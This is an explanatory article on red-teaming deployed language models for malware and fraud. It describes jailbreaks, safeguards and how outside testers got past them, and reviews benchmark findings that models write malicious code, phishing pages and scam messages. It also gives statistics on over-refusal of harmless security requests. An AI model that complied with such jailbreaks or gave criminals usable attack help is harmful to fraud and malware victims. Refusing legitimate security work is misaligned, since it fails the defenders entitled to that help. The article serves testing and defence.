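# Red-teaming language models for malicious code and fraud: how tests are run, judged and reported

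## What red-teaming a deployed language model involves

Red-teaming means testing a system by acting as an adversary would, to find its failures before real adversaries do. Testers of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, mostly ask for things the model should not provide and examine its responses. A tester concerned with crime might ask for a program that locks a victim's files until a ransom is paid, or for a message that impersonates a bank. If the model refuses, the tester revises the request and tries again, recording each attempt and the model's final response.

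Red-teamers revise their prompts as they find a model's weak spots, whereas a benchmark test puts one fixed list of prompts to every model and scores the answers automatically. The British communications regulator Ofcom, in *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), counted this flexibility among red-teaming's main advantages. However, when testers fit their prompts to one model, their results are hard to compare with those for another.

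### What stands between the tester and an answer

Red-teaming a deployed model, one that customers can already use, usually means testing the developer's safeguards as well as the model itself. Safeguards are everything the developer uses to stop the model from giving harmful help. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic lists safety training, classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring.

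Through safety training, the developer teaches the model to decline dangerous requests, which the tester sees as refusals. Classifiers are smaller, separate AI systems that check requests and responses during a conversation and block those that look harmful. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), when a classifier on Fable 5 blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the request goes to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8. A tester who missed the notice would score an answer from the wrong model.

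Anthropic set these classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, a band it calls the safety margin. Much security work is dual use, meaning it is useful to both defenders and attackers. For example, someone who searches a company's code for flaws may want to repair them or to break in. A wide margin stops more attackers but also causes more over-refusal, in which the system declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. The refusal rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model declines. A system that blocked everything would have a perfect refusal rate, so a high rate is weak evidence of good safeguards unless the tester also tries harmless requests.

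The same model may also have different defences against malicious code and against fraud. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers are meant to block phishing messages that deliver malware, but they don't cover fraud and scams that involve no malware or other hacking. Separate classifiers cover some of the excluded topics. A good result on malware requests is therefore weak evidence of how the same product handles a romance scam.

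Account monitoring works more slowly. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity over one year, after automated safeguards and human investigators identified them. An outside researcher who asks for ransomware forty times produces much the same account activity as a criminal, and may lose the account halfway through a study.

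The developer can change any of these layers without notice. Anthropic warns that its classifiers may change as it learns from their use. After researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier in under three weeks. By Anthropic's own figures, the new version blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding requests than before. Even around the model's launch, testers worked on different versions of the safeguards. SC Media reported that Trajectory Labs, an outside partner, got past an earlier version fitted to Opus 4.8, while the UK's AI Security Institute tested the launch version. A finding about "Fable 5" is therefore hard to interpret without the test date and the version of the safeguards.

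### Jailbreaks, narrow and universal

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Jailbreaks differ in how much they get from the model and how widely they work. Suppose a bookshop runs a chatbot whose developer has trained it never to give away the ending of a novel, and has added a classifier that also blocks anything close to an ending, such as a list of who appears in the last chapter. A customer who obtains the list has found a minor jailbreak, since the list gives away little. A prompt that reveals the murderer in one detective story but fails on every other book is a narrow jailbreak. If a single technique reveals the ending of almost any novel in the shop, the jailbreak is universal.

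Anthropic sorts jailbreaks in roughly this way, and classed all those reported for Fable 5 by the end of June 2026 as minor. There is less agreement on how broad a jailbreak must be to count as universal. Anthropic calls a jailbreak universal if it unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviours. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, defines a universal jailbreak as the same added text working across many different requests, potentially in unrelated domains. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines it as a technique that overrides safeguards across a range of categories of harmful request.

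The wording of a result affects how it sounds. Anthropic wrote on June 30 that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. SC Media reported that AISI had needed only a few hours to develop a jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws, and about two days to extend it to multi-step tasks. The two statements may well be compatible, but each on its own gives a very different picture of the model.

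AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, but the effort required varies widely. For biological misuse, the expert time it needed rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart, though that figure does not apply to malware or fraud. The effort required has not risen steadily. According to CNAS, as of January 2026 red-teamers had spent over 1,700 hours on one of Anthropic's defences without finding a universal jailbreak, although narrower ones were found. In April AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

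### Where the practice came from

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces red-teaming back hundreds of years to warfare and religious settings. By the 1960s, the US military was using the term "red team" when it modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour, and a blue team represented the United States. The computer security field adopted the term for modelling an attacker and mapping a system's weak points from the attacker's perspective. Some writers in that field insist that red-teaming is not an audit, because people who think they are being audited may share less about weaknesses.

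Two 2022 studies set much of the pattern for red-teaming language models. In one, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind automated the whole process. One language model wrote test questions, the chatbot under test replied, and a classifier flagged the offensive replies. Half a million questions, written without examples of past failures, drew 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. The team then trained the question-writing model with a reward for offensive replies, which raised the rate above 40%. But 78% of the questions now contained the same word, because the training had settled on one weak spot. Reporting only the success rate would hide this loss of coverage.

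*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) relied on people instead. Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers, asked them to make an AI assistant behave badly over a few turns of conversation, and released the resulting 38,961 attacks. The workers rated their own success from 0 to 4. Models that Anthropic had trained on human preferences became harder to attack as they grew larger, whereas plain models showed no such trend. The most resistant systems generated sixteen replies and kept the two least harmful, but they tended to resist attacks by being evasive, an early form of over-refusal. About 50 workers produced some 80% of the attacks, so the data reflect the habits of a fairly small group.

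Neither study applies directly to crime. Perez and colleagues looked mainly for offensive text, and Ganguli and colleagues let the workers decide what counted as harmful without knowing the workers' expertise. Most people can recognise an insult, but finding out whether a piece of malicious code would work requires a specialist or a computer to run it.

By 2024 the word "red-teaming" covered many kinds of exercise. Feffer and colleagues compared six, including the two from 2022, others at Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON. The exercises differed in purpose, in what the testers examined, in setting and in what happened to the results. Some organisations ran a single round, while others used early results to steer later rounds. Testers with little time tended to return to whichever harm was easiest to produce, and could leave harder ones untested.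 Only half of the exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour. Feffer and colleagues concluded that presenting red-teaming as the answer to every risk verges on "security theater". They did not reject the practice, and proposed questions for testers to answer before, during and after an exercise, starting with which version of the model they are testing and which safeguards it already has.

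### Who tests, and with what access

Developers have the most access to a model. They can test it before release, with or without its safeguards, and examine its internal workings. They also decide when it is ready to sell, which is one reason to have others test it too.

Government institutes come closest to them. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. MeriTalk reports that CAISI has also renegotiated its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The new agreements allow testing before and after release, and developers may hand over models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). In Britain, AISI worked with OpenAI and Anthropic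 on biological risks and found dozens of vulnerabilities.

Other companies test by invitation or as business partners, as Trajectory Labs and Amazon did with Fable 5. Non-profits sometimes contribute shared materials. Ofcom cites the Allen Institute for AI, which released 100,000 prompts for testing whether models produce toxic text. Academics and independent researchers without a special arrangement use the same product as any paying customer. Some developers reward them for reporting jailbreaks, but Ofcom found that some researchers and civil society groups could not carry out independent assessments.

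What testers can learn depends on their access to the model. Testing a model without safeguards shows what it is capable of, but not how hard a criminal would have to work to use those capabilities. A tester with an ordinary account sees roughly what a criminal customer would see, and cannot easily tell whether a poor answer came from a model that lacked the skill or from safeguards that held it back.

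### Evidence of real misuse

Of the 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues analysed, 560 (about two thirds) had used Claude to develop malware. The sample was selective, because the researchers included only accounts whose activity they could describe in detail.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a scam network, very likely based in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to run fake personas and to write and translate messages to victims. Its members moved between investment, romance and gambling scams and also posed as police. OpenAI estimated from the scammers' conversations that they may have reached hundreds of people, but could not verify the losses they mentioned. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a larger case, in which a studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April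 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people on those apps.

In these reports, companies describe their own customers, and Anthropic says it chose notable cases rather than typical ones. The reports establish that the misuse happens, but they are a poor guide to how common it is or how much of the harm would have occurred anyway.

Cases of real misuse bear on how to design a test. In the dating-app case, no single exchange revealed the fraud, because the operator's instructions read like those of an ordinary companion service. In another case, which Anthropic attributes to an Iranian actor, Claude refused nine out of ten direct, openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the purpose was harder to see. A test made up only of openly criminal requests would probably have made the safeguards look more reliable than they were.

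### The stages of a test

Ofcom divides a red-teaming exercise into four steps: set up the team and its objectives, write and enter the prompts, analyse the outputs, and act on the findings, perhaps by publishing them. Findings about malicious code and fraud can be dangerous, so it makes sense to split the later steps further.

1. The testers choose the requests. They decide which crimes to cover, and add harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones in order to detect over-refusal.
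2. They probe the model, revising requests that it refuses, up to a limit they have set on queries, hours or money.
3. They judge the responses. A person, a program or another language model decides whether each one would have served an attacker, since a model can agree to help and then produce something useless.
4. They grade the severity of any jailbreak, asking among other things how far it takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
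5. They report what they found to the developer, who needs enough detail to reproduce the problem and time to fix it.
6. They publish, leaving in what other researchers need to check the work and taking out what would give a criminal a working method.

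## Test requests for malicious code

A test of how a model handles malicious code starts with a list of requests, and the choice of requests largely determines what the result can mean. Testers seldom write the whole list themselves. Research groups published at least thirteen collections of requests for malicious programs between July 2023 and October 2025, and Young and Moody (2026) reviewed them all in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*. They searched five academic databases up to May 2026 and kept collections that score whether code-writing models or agents refuse to write malicious software. (An agent is a model that can run commands and work through many steps by itself.) They recorded how each team had built its collection and what it had reported, but ran no models themselves.

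### Refusals, flaws and explanations

The term "code security" covers two different tests. In one, the tester asks for malware and checks whether the model declines. In the other, the tester sets an ordinary programming task and checks whether the model's code contains flaws that an attacker could exploit. A model that refuses every request for ransomware could still write an insecure login page. Young and Moody found that a substantial share of the benchmarks presented as code security are of the second kind, and they excluded them.

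The distinction between the two kinds of test is less clear than the review suggests. One of the thirteen collections, Scam2Prompt, consists of 1,559 harmless-looking requests of the sort a developer might make, which led models to write code containing links to scam websites. The user in this scenario asks for nothing malicious, so the model should write the program without the scam link, and a refusal would fail an innocent user. That puts Scam2Prompt closer to the second kind of test and would make a refusal rate hard to interpret. Scam2Prompt instead counts malicious links in the output, and reports malicious code in 12.7% to 43.8% of cases, depending on the model.

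Young and Moody's second distinction, within refusal testing, is between asking for a working program and asking how one works. A user can ask a model to write a keylogger, which secretly records what someone types, or to explain how keyloggers work. The program may run as it stands, but someone with only the explanation still has to build one. Several collections contain both kinds of request without separating them, so two models could get the same refusal rate even if one refuses only to write malware and the other refuses only to discuss it.

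Young and Moody report that thirteen models specialised for coding refused nearly all requests for harmful information but refused requests for harmful programs less often. The gap between the two refusal rates ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points, depending on the model. These figures come from Young and Moody's own unpublished companion work, so outsiders cannot yet check how they were produced.

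The 71.8-point gap may also be partly due to the choice of AdvBench, a 2023 collection of short requests about malware, fraud, weapons and disinformation. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (Young and Moody, 2026) describes the companion study's 388 information requests, all of which come from AdvBench. Its creators reported at the time that safety-trained models refused almost all of its requests when they were asked plainly. If the companion study compared the 388 requests with malware requests from other collections, the two groups differed in subject and age as well as in what they asked for. A comparison within AdvBench, which also contains 129 requests for programs, would be fairer. The distinction between requests for information and requests for programs still seems sound, because an explanation and a program give an attacker different things.

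### What the thirteen collections measure

The collections range from 100 to 12,662 prompts. The smallest, JailbreakBench, is a general test of misuse in which only about ten items concern malware. The largest, CySecBench, used language models to write and filter its requests. The counts aren't directly comparable, because some teams count single requests and others count test cases or types of behaviour.

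Young and Moody identify seven ways of building a collection of test requests. Some researchers write every request by hand, which keeps the collection small. Others have a language model produce requests in bulk, or work backwards from malicious code found in public repositories. The most common method is to write a modest number of requests and then multiply them with templates. Thousands of prompts may therefore come from a few hundred ideas, so a collection's size is a poor guide to its variety.

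How a team selects its requests can also bias the result. Scam2Prompt kept only requests that had produced malicious code from all four models used to build its test set. This is a reasonable way to find hard cases, but the resulting rates do not measure how often ordinary programming requests produce a scam link.

The collections also differ in the setting they test. Ten of the thirteen consist only of single requests, each with a single response. One includes whole conversations, and two place the model inside a coding agent. In JAWS-Bench, one of the two agent collections, the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that drew a response judged harmful) was about 1.6 times as high inside an agent as with plain prompts, so a company that deploys a coding agent would learn rather little from results on a chatbot.

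Young and Moody argue that published refusal rates from different collections are not comparable, and they decline to average them. An 80% refusal rate on one collection may not reflect the same behavior as an 80% rate on another. Reported rates also vary widely. On AdvBench, refusal was close to 100% for plain requests. On CIRCLE, a 2025 collection that asks models to run code that would exhaust a computer's memory, processor or disk, OpenAI's o4-mini refused 7.1% of risky requests and its GPT-4.1 refused 0.5%. These figures alone do not show how much of the difference is due to the models and how much to the requests.

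None of the thirteen teams reports a Fleiss' kappa for its refusal labels, though some checked their judges in other ways. Fleiss' kappa is a standard measure of how much several judges agree beyond chance.

Young and Moody merged the collections' lists of malware types into 22 categories and estimated how many prompts fall into each. Remote-access trojans, spyware, ransomware, data theft, network attacks and phishing each appear in at least seven collections. Attacks on firmware (the software built into hardware), on connected devices and on the supply chain of software components get little coverage. The estimates are rough, because some teams published no breakdown and Young and Moody then assumed an even spread. Some gaps may be impossible to fill with this kind of test. A firmware attack, for example, usually requires a copy of the target's firmware and equipment to test it on, which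 a one-line request does not supply.

### How the mix of requests sets the result

*RMCBench* (Chen, Ning and colleagues, 2024) shows in detail how the mix of requests produces the headline figure. The researchers presented it as the first benchmark of how well models resist requests for malicious code. They collected 392 public code repositories related to malware and had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise what the code did. Two of them then removed irrelevant and duplicate summaries and wrote requests from the rest. The finished set has 473 prompts covering eleven types of malicious code.

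In 282 of these prompts, the tester describes a program in words and asks the model to write it. Chen and colleagues sorted these 282 into three levels: openly malicious requests, less explicit ones, and less explicit ones with jailbreak text from a public website. In the other 191, the tester supplies malicious code and asks the model to complete it or translate it into another programming language. The team used all 473 prompts to test eleven models of the time, including ChatGPT-4 and several versions of Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models.

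| Part of RMCBench | Prompts | Mean refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Written request, openly malicious | 80 | 60.80% |
| Written request, less explicit | 102 | 28.43% |
| Written request, less explicit, with jailbreak text | 100 | 36.18% |
| Completing malicious code | 100 | 15.36% |
| Translating malicious code | 91 | 7.29% |
| All prompts | 473 | 28.71% |

The overall figure of 28.71% is the average of the five parts, weighted by the number of prompts in each. The same eleven models would have scored 60.80% if the team had used only openly malicious requests, and 7.29% if it had used only translation tasks. Either choice would have been acceptable, but a reader who saw only the total would have drawn very different conclusions about the models.

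Adding a known jailbreak to a request does not reliably make a test harder. Chen and colleagues conclude that jailbreak text written for OpenAI's models can also lower the refusal rates of other models, but on average the models refused the requests with jailbreak text more often than the less explicit requests without it. The average includes many weak jailbreaks, because the team drew its 100 jailbreak prompts at random from 7,956 possible combinations. Some developers may also have already trained their models to recognise text that had circulated publicly.

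In RMCBench's ranking, Llama-2-13B refused most often, at 48.84%, while ChatGPT-4 came sixth, at 35.73%. These rates don't measure whether the code in the remaining answers would have worked. RedCode, another of the thirteen collections, examined this and found that more capable models such as GPT-4 wrote more effective harmful software. A small model that refuses half of all requests and writes broken code for the rest may be less dangerous than a strong one that refuses more. RMCBench's results are also out of date, because developers have replaced the models of 2024 several times.

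MalwareBench, which Haoyang Li and colleagues released in 2025, separates the subject of a request from its presentation. According to Young and Moody, the team wrote 320 requests by hand, covering six broad areas, such as information theft and denial of service, and 29 narrower functions. It then applied each of eleven jailbreak methods to every request, producing 3,520 prompts. The 29 models tested declined an average of 60.93% of the plain requests and 39.92% of the jailbreak versions. Since the underlying requests are the same, differences in subject cannot explain the 21-point drop. RMCBench does not allow such a clean comparison because its openly malicious requests and its jailbreak prompts cover different tasks.

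The 3,520 prompts cover only 320 distinct tasks, so if models treat one of those tasks as harmless, it counts eleven times. The average also covers models with anywhere from 350 million to 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and it describes no particular product. Results can differ greatly between products. On CySecBench, a jailbreak technique developed by the collection's creators succeeded 17.4% of the time with Claude and 88.4% with Gemini. Models refused about 61% of both the plain requests in MalwareBench and the openly malicious ones in RMCBench, but this is probably a coincidence, as the requests and most of the models were different.

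### Sorting requests by what they ask for

Refusal rates can be hard to interpret when a test mixes requests for programs with requests for explanations. One remedy is to sort existing requests, as Young and Moody did in 2026 to produce a bank of 1,554 requests for malicious programs. They began with 17,175 prompts from RMCBench, MalwareBench, CySecBench and AdvBench. They took only the 320 original requests from MalwareBench, and they cut CySecBench from 12,662 prompts to 1,820 by keeping those whose wording appeared to ask for code. This left 3,133 candidates from the four sources.

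Five language models from different companies then labelled each candidate as a request for code or for knowledge, and the label chosen by at least three was used. A request counted as code if the expected answer was software that could run, and as knowledge if the expected answer was text, even when the request began with a verb such as "create" or "develop". Young and Moody had first tried four labels, including one for mixed requests, but in the pilot the models agreed less often, and they disagreed mainly about what counted as mixed. After a final check of length and quality, 1,554 code requests remained, along with the 388 knowledge requests from AdvBench.

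The panel labelled 1,125 (62%) of the 1,820 CySecBench prompts that had passed the filter as requests for knowledge. The unfiltered collection even includes textbook questions, such as a request for a well-known public list of common web security flaws. A refusal rate on the whole of CySecBench therefore mostly measures how models respond to requests for something other than malicious code. The share of knowledge requests was 75% in AdvBench, while RMCBench and MalwareBench consisted entirely of code requests.

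The labels are based on agreement among models, and Young and Moody did not compare them with human judgments. The bank also contains no measurements of how any model responds to the requests, and Young and Moody leave those measurements to companion work.

The bank also mixes different kinds of prompts under a single label. Young and Moody left out MalwareBench's jailbreak versions because they thought such rewriting would confuse the comparison between code and knowledge. But they kept all 473 prompts from RMCBench, including 100 with jailbreak text and 191 that supply existing malicious code. These two groups make up nearly a fifth of the bank, and Chen and colleagues found refusal rates from 7% to 36% for prompts of these kinds. Testers who use the bank would do well to report the results for them separately.

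A second version, *Code as a Weapon* (Young and Moody, 2026), followed within the same month. It extended the sorting to eight collections, which yielded 4,748 code requests and 1,923 knowledge requests. A new panel of models gave the same label as the first panel to 94.45% of the prompts that both had sorted. Young and Moody state that the panels had no model in common, although both lists include Qwen3-Coder-Next. About a fifth of the larger bank's code requests (971) come from Scam2Prompt. They are correctly labeled as code requests because the developers want a program, but they ask for nothing malicious. A model that refused all 4,748 requests would therefore get a perfect score despite refusing 971 harmless ones. The smaller bank, or the larger one without Scam2Prompt, seems better for refusal testing.

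### Dual use

Sorting requests by form does not settle whether the model should refuse them. That decision is easy for ransomware but harder for dual-use requests, such as one to break into a computer system, because companies also pay specialists to attempt break-ins.

Some researchers leave out requests that could have a harmless purpose. For *Code Red!*, Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues (2025) wrote 509 prompts by hand, 155 of them about malware and the rest about copyright violations and other unfair or dangerous uses of code. They discarded vague prompts and those with a plausible harmless purpose, then tested 70 models. This makes the scores easier to interpret, because almost anyone would count compliance with a clearly harmful request as a failure. But it also removes the ambiguous requests, which are the hardest for safeguards to handle, so a good score doesn't measure how a model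 responds to a professional security tester or a criminal who might pass for one.

A developer with paying customers cannot leave these cases out. Anthropic has published the four categories that its classifiers for Claude Fable 5 are supposed to tell apart, ordered from most to least dangerous.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Developing ransomware, spyware or other malware; sabotaging power or water systems; hiding an attack from security software | Block every request |
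| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attempting a break-in to find weaknesses); developing exploits, which turn a software flaw into a way in | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to users it knows to be legitimate |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning systems open to the public; finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
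| Benign use | Fixing known flaws; analysing logs; taking malware apart to study it; education | Allow; any block is likely to be a mistake |

Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the techniques it prohibits, such as those for evading detection. It blocks them because they help attackers much more than defenders and often appear in real attacks. In the high-risk category, whether work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and with whose permission. A typical test request is one or two sentences long and doesn't include this information.

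These categories suggest how a tester might score each part of a set. A refusal is correct for prohibited requests and an error for benign ones. For requests in between, a refusal mainly shows that the safeguards follow the developer's policy, and another developer could reasonably choose a different one. Many published collections mix these cases. RMCBench, for instance, includes both ransomware and the exploitation of vulnerabilities among its eleven types. Anthropic's scheme prohibits ransomware but classifies writing an exploit as high-risk dual use, and a single refusal rate gives both the same weight.

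A request can also change category without any change in its wording. Anthropic classes a search for software flaws as high-risk if other widely available models could not find the flaws, and as low-risk if they could. As rival models improve, some searches will move from high-risk to low-risk, so test sets that label requests by category will need relabeling from time to time.

The distinction between programs and explanations fits these categories only partly. Anthropic counts education, discussion of past vulnerabilities and high-level descriptions of attacks as benign. Under this policy, a model would be wrong to refuse to explain in general terms how a keylogger works, but a test that treats every security question as an attack would score that refusal as correct. Young and Moody argue similarly, from the defender's side, that people learn to fix vulnerabilities partly by discussing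 them openly, and that refusing explanations along with malicious programs would hinder teaching and research.

### Harmless requests and over-refusal

Testers cannot detect over-refusal with only malicious requests, and the 1,554-prompt bank has this limitation by design. Its 388 comparison requests don't help, because they are also for harmful things. To measure over-refusal, testers must add requests that the model should answer and count refusals of those separately.

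The most informative legitimate requests closely resemble malicious ones. Backup software encrypts files, as ransomware does, and parental controls may record what happens on a computer. If a model refuses a request for backup software, it has probably reacted to the vocabulary rather than the purpose. Anthropic's lists of benign and low-risk uses include other subjects for these requests, such as studying captured malware. It is wise to keep the two groups separate, because Anthropic considers refusals of benign requests errors, while many refusals of low-risk requests are part of its deliberate safety margin. That margin is wider on Fable 5 than on earlier models.

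Some test collections include harmless requests that resemble malicious ones. CyberSecEval 2, which Meta released in 2024, introduced a false refusal rate, the share of harmless security requests that a model refuses. JailbreakBench pairs each of its 100 harmful behaviours with a harmless counterpart. XSTest does something similar for sensitive-sounding requests in general. Pairs are especially useful because both requests have the same subject, so a difference in refusals is more likely to reflect the purpose of the request.

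Even a low rate of over-refusal can affect many people, since most users are not criminals. Suppose that 100 out of every 10,000 security requests are malicious, and that a system refuses 95% of the malicious requests and 5% of the harmless ones. It would refuse 95 malicious requests and 495 harmless ones, so more than four in five refusals would be of harmless requests. If only 10 of the 10,000 were malicious, that share would be about 98%. The real proportion of malicious requests is uncertain and surely varies between products, which is a reason to publish both refusal rates and let readers apply their own estimate.

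Ordinary programming tasks provide an easier check. *SkillShield* (2026) studies security instructions that a company can add to a coding agent's standing instructions. It tested six models on 731 harmless software tasks, in 36 combinations of model and instructions, and counted only refusals on safety grounds. In 32 of the combinations, the model refused at most 0.68% of the tasks, or about five. In the worst case it refused 16.3%, or about 119, while the same model refused about two under a different set of instructions. The better set mostly named specific commands that harmless tasks do not contain. The worse set consisted of broad principles drawn from earlier failures, and some of their warning signs also appear in ordinary work.

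The result shows that the same security measure can cause a lot of over-refusal in one model and almost none in another. But few of these tasks are likely to resemble an attack, so a model could pass nearly all of them and still refuse to help a hospital technician who wants to understand the malware on a ward computer.

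## Test requests for phishing, scams and other fraud

A request for ransomware strongly suggests criminal intent, because ransomware has hardly any honest use, but a request for a fraudulent message can look entirely ordinary. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, note that malicious and legitimate messages can be identical in form.

Phishing is a fraud in which a criminal poses as somebody the victim trusts, usually to get a password or a payment. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI-written phishing, describes four common parts of a phishing message: a made-up situation or identity, an action for the reader to take, some pressure to take it, and a means of doing so, such as a link. A bank's genuine notice about a blocked card has much the same parts, but the card really is blocked and the link leads to the bank.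 A model can't check either fact from the wording.

Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, built their tests around Britain's Fraud Act 2006. Under that act, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a statement that they know is or might be untrue or misleading, intending to make a gain or cause a loss. The crime therefore depends on the person's honesty and intentions as well as their words, but a model has no evidence of a user's honesty or intentions beyond what the user reveals. The safeguards have clearly failed if a model helps after testers state a criminal purpose. When testers hide the purpose, the model may have just answered a plausible request, and a refusal could be over-refusal.

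Fraud also tends to unfold over a conversation. In the dating-app operation that Anthropic reported, no single exchange revealed the scheme. Researchers have therefore tested models on single messages, fake web pages and whole conversations, and as agents that run the fraud themselves.

Most of the research so far is about email. A review by Chen, Wu and colleagues started from 10,400 search results and kept 56 papers, the earliest from 2021. By its classification, about three quarters of the papers concern email, six concern conversations, three concern text messages and three concern voice calls. The review leaves out web pages because their effect depends heavily on visual design. It also sorts methods of producing phishing text by what the attacker controls: the request, the conversation, the automated workflow around the model, or the model's own training. A test that uses a fixed list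 of single requests covers only a small part of that range.

### Single messages

Heiding and Lermen sent six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 40 requests each for messages aimed at older people. Ten were openly for phishing, twenty used simple jailbreaks of two kinds, and ten had no stated criminal purpose. They used a seventh model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge whether each response counted as a success for the attacker.

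Claude and GPT-5 helped least. Each of the other four complied with at least 70% of the requests in one or more of the groups. Since each model received only ten requests per group, small differences between models mean little.

The requests with no stated purpose are the hardest to interpret because they include requests for messages that an honest person might send to a relative. Heiding and Lermen instructed the judging model to count any phishing message as a failure, even one with a disclaimer, but nothing in an unexplained family message marks it as phishing, so writing one may have been harmless. The openly criminal requests are better evidence about safeguards, though real fraudsters have little reason to state their purpose so openly.

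*GuardPhish* (Mishra, Varshney and Sahithi, 2026) tested whether models help with phishing because they fail to recognise it. Each model first had to label a request as phishing or legitimate, and then separately received the same request as a task to carry out. Mishra and colleagues call it an "enforcement gap" when a model labels a request as phishing but produces the content anyway.

Their collection has 70,015 requests for web pages, emails, text messages and voice calls. About half of the requests are legitimate. Some of the phishing requests state their purpose, while others place it in a plausible context. Eight open models, which anyone can download, ran on local machines without a developer's classifiers or account monitoring. Models that recognised up to 96% of phishing requests still wrote phishing content, and the attack success rate reached 98.5% for voice scams. Both figures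 are maximums and may come from different models. Even so, it is hard to attribute the compliance to a failure to recognise what the user wanted.

The detection figures are probably somewhat too high. Five models voted on the correct label for each request, and human experts settled 2,889 unclear cases. Those five models come from the same families as the models the study scored, so a high detection rate partly reflects agreement between similar models.

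The labels also show that a phishing filter could easily cause over-refusal. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, labelled about 26% of the legitimate requests as phishing, compared with about 5% for Google's Gemma 2 27B. Many of the mislabelled requests were about teaching people to recognise a scam, and would suit the harmless half of a test.

### Fake web pages

A phishing page has to look like the original and capture what the visitor types. Earlier studies mostly checked whether the right components appeared in the code. *PHISHGEN* (Ji, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead loaded each generated page in a browser, submitted made-up login details, and checked whether the page's code had saved them.

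One study asked 14 models to imitate the login pages of Amazon, Facebook, PayPal and Wells Fargo. The 30,192 requests produced 28,121 pages that displayed properly, of which 10,889 (38.7%) worked from start to finish. The most common fault was a page that accepted the details and then failed to store them. On average, 61 paid participants rated the pages 2.02 out of 5 for similarity to the real ones. Counting only whether a model produced a page would therefore have greatly overstated what an attacker obtained.

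The requests sent to the ten commercial and open models never included the word "phishing". Only four "uncensored" models, which others had altered to remove their safety restrictions, also received a version with the word. Ji and colleagues counted 96.8% of the answers as bypassing the safeguards. But if a request looked like a web-design job, the model may have had nothing to refuse, so the figure is weak evidence of how these models respond to a stated intention to steal passwords.

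Counting refusals can also make a model's safeguards look weaker than they may be. GPT-5 answered about 81% of the requests, but only about 34% of its pages worked, against 89.7% for the older GPT-4.1. The imitated company's name appeared on about a tenth of GPT-5's pages, compared with 94% of GPT-4.1's. Some of GPT-5's pages sent the visitor to the genuine site without saving anything, which Ji and colleagues cautiously suggest may have been harmless behaviour rather than a coding error.

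The uncensored models, by contrast, answered nearly everything, but even their best results rarely exceeded 45.4% working pages. All of them were fairly small, so the result doesn't predict how a much stronger model would perform with its safeguards removed.

For comparison, Ji and colleagues examined 64 phishing kits, ready-made packages that criminals had used against the same four companies. Of these, 37 worked (57.8%), a lower rate than for GPT-4.1, Llama 4 or Gemini. The comparison somewhat favors the models. The researchers could not check 13 kits because nobody had filled in where the stolen details should go, and excluding these raises the kits' rate to 72.5%, slightly above Gemini's 70.9%. The researchers had also revised requests and regenerated 9,383 unsatisfactory pages before the final count, so the models' results include some human help.

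### Conversations with a would-be fraudster

Mai and colleagues at AISI studied a model that advises a criminal over several questions. They chose romance scams, identity theft, and CEO fraud, in which the criminal impersonates an executive to get an employee to transfer money. Law enforcement and policy experts checked the scenarios. Each conversation had twelve questions, two for each of six stages of the crime, from planning and research on the victim to avoiding detection and reaching more people.

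The researchers wrote two versions of every conversation that asked for the same information, one stating the criminal purpose and the other giving an innocent-sounding reason. They tested fourteen models in 1,674 conversations, which produced 20,088 responses. A judging model scored each response from 1 to 6 on two scales. "Actionability" measures how ready the material is for use in an attack, with 1 for a refusal, 2 for generic information and 4 for something usable as it stands. "Information access" measures how far the response goes beyond what a web search would find, based on experts' expectations rather than an actual search.

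Most of the responses would have been of little use to a criminal. For actionability, 88.5% scored 1 or 2, and 5.6% scored 4 or more. Among responses from the uncensored models, 22.5% scored 4 or more.

Hiding the purpose raised the average score by 0.86 points for actionability and 1.20 for information access. Both versions broke the crime into the same twelve steps, so the difference measures the effect of the stated purpose. Mai and colleagues attribute it to breaking the crime into harmless-looking questions, but measuring that effect would require a comparison with a single, undivided request. The design is still valuable because it isolates stated purpose more cleanly than the other fraud studies here do.

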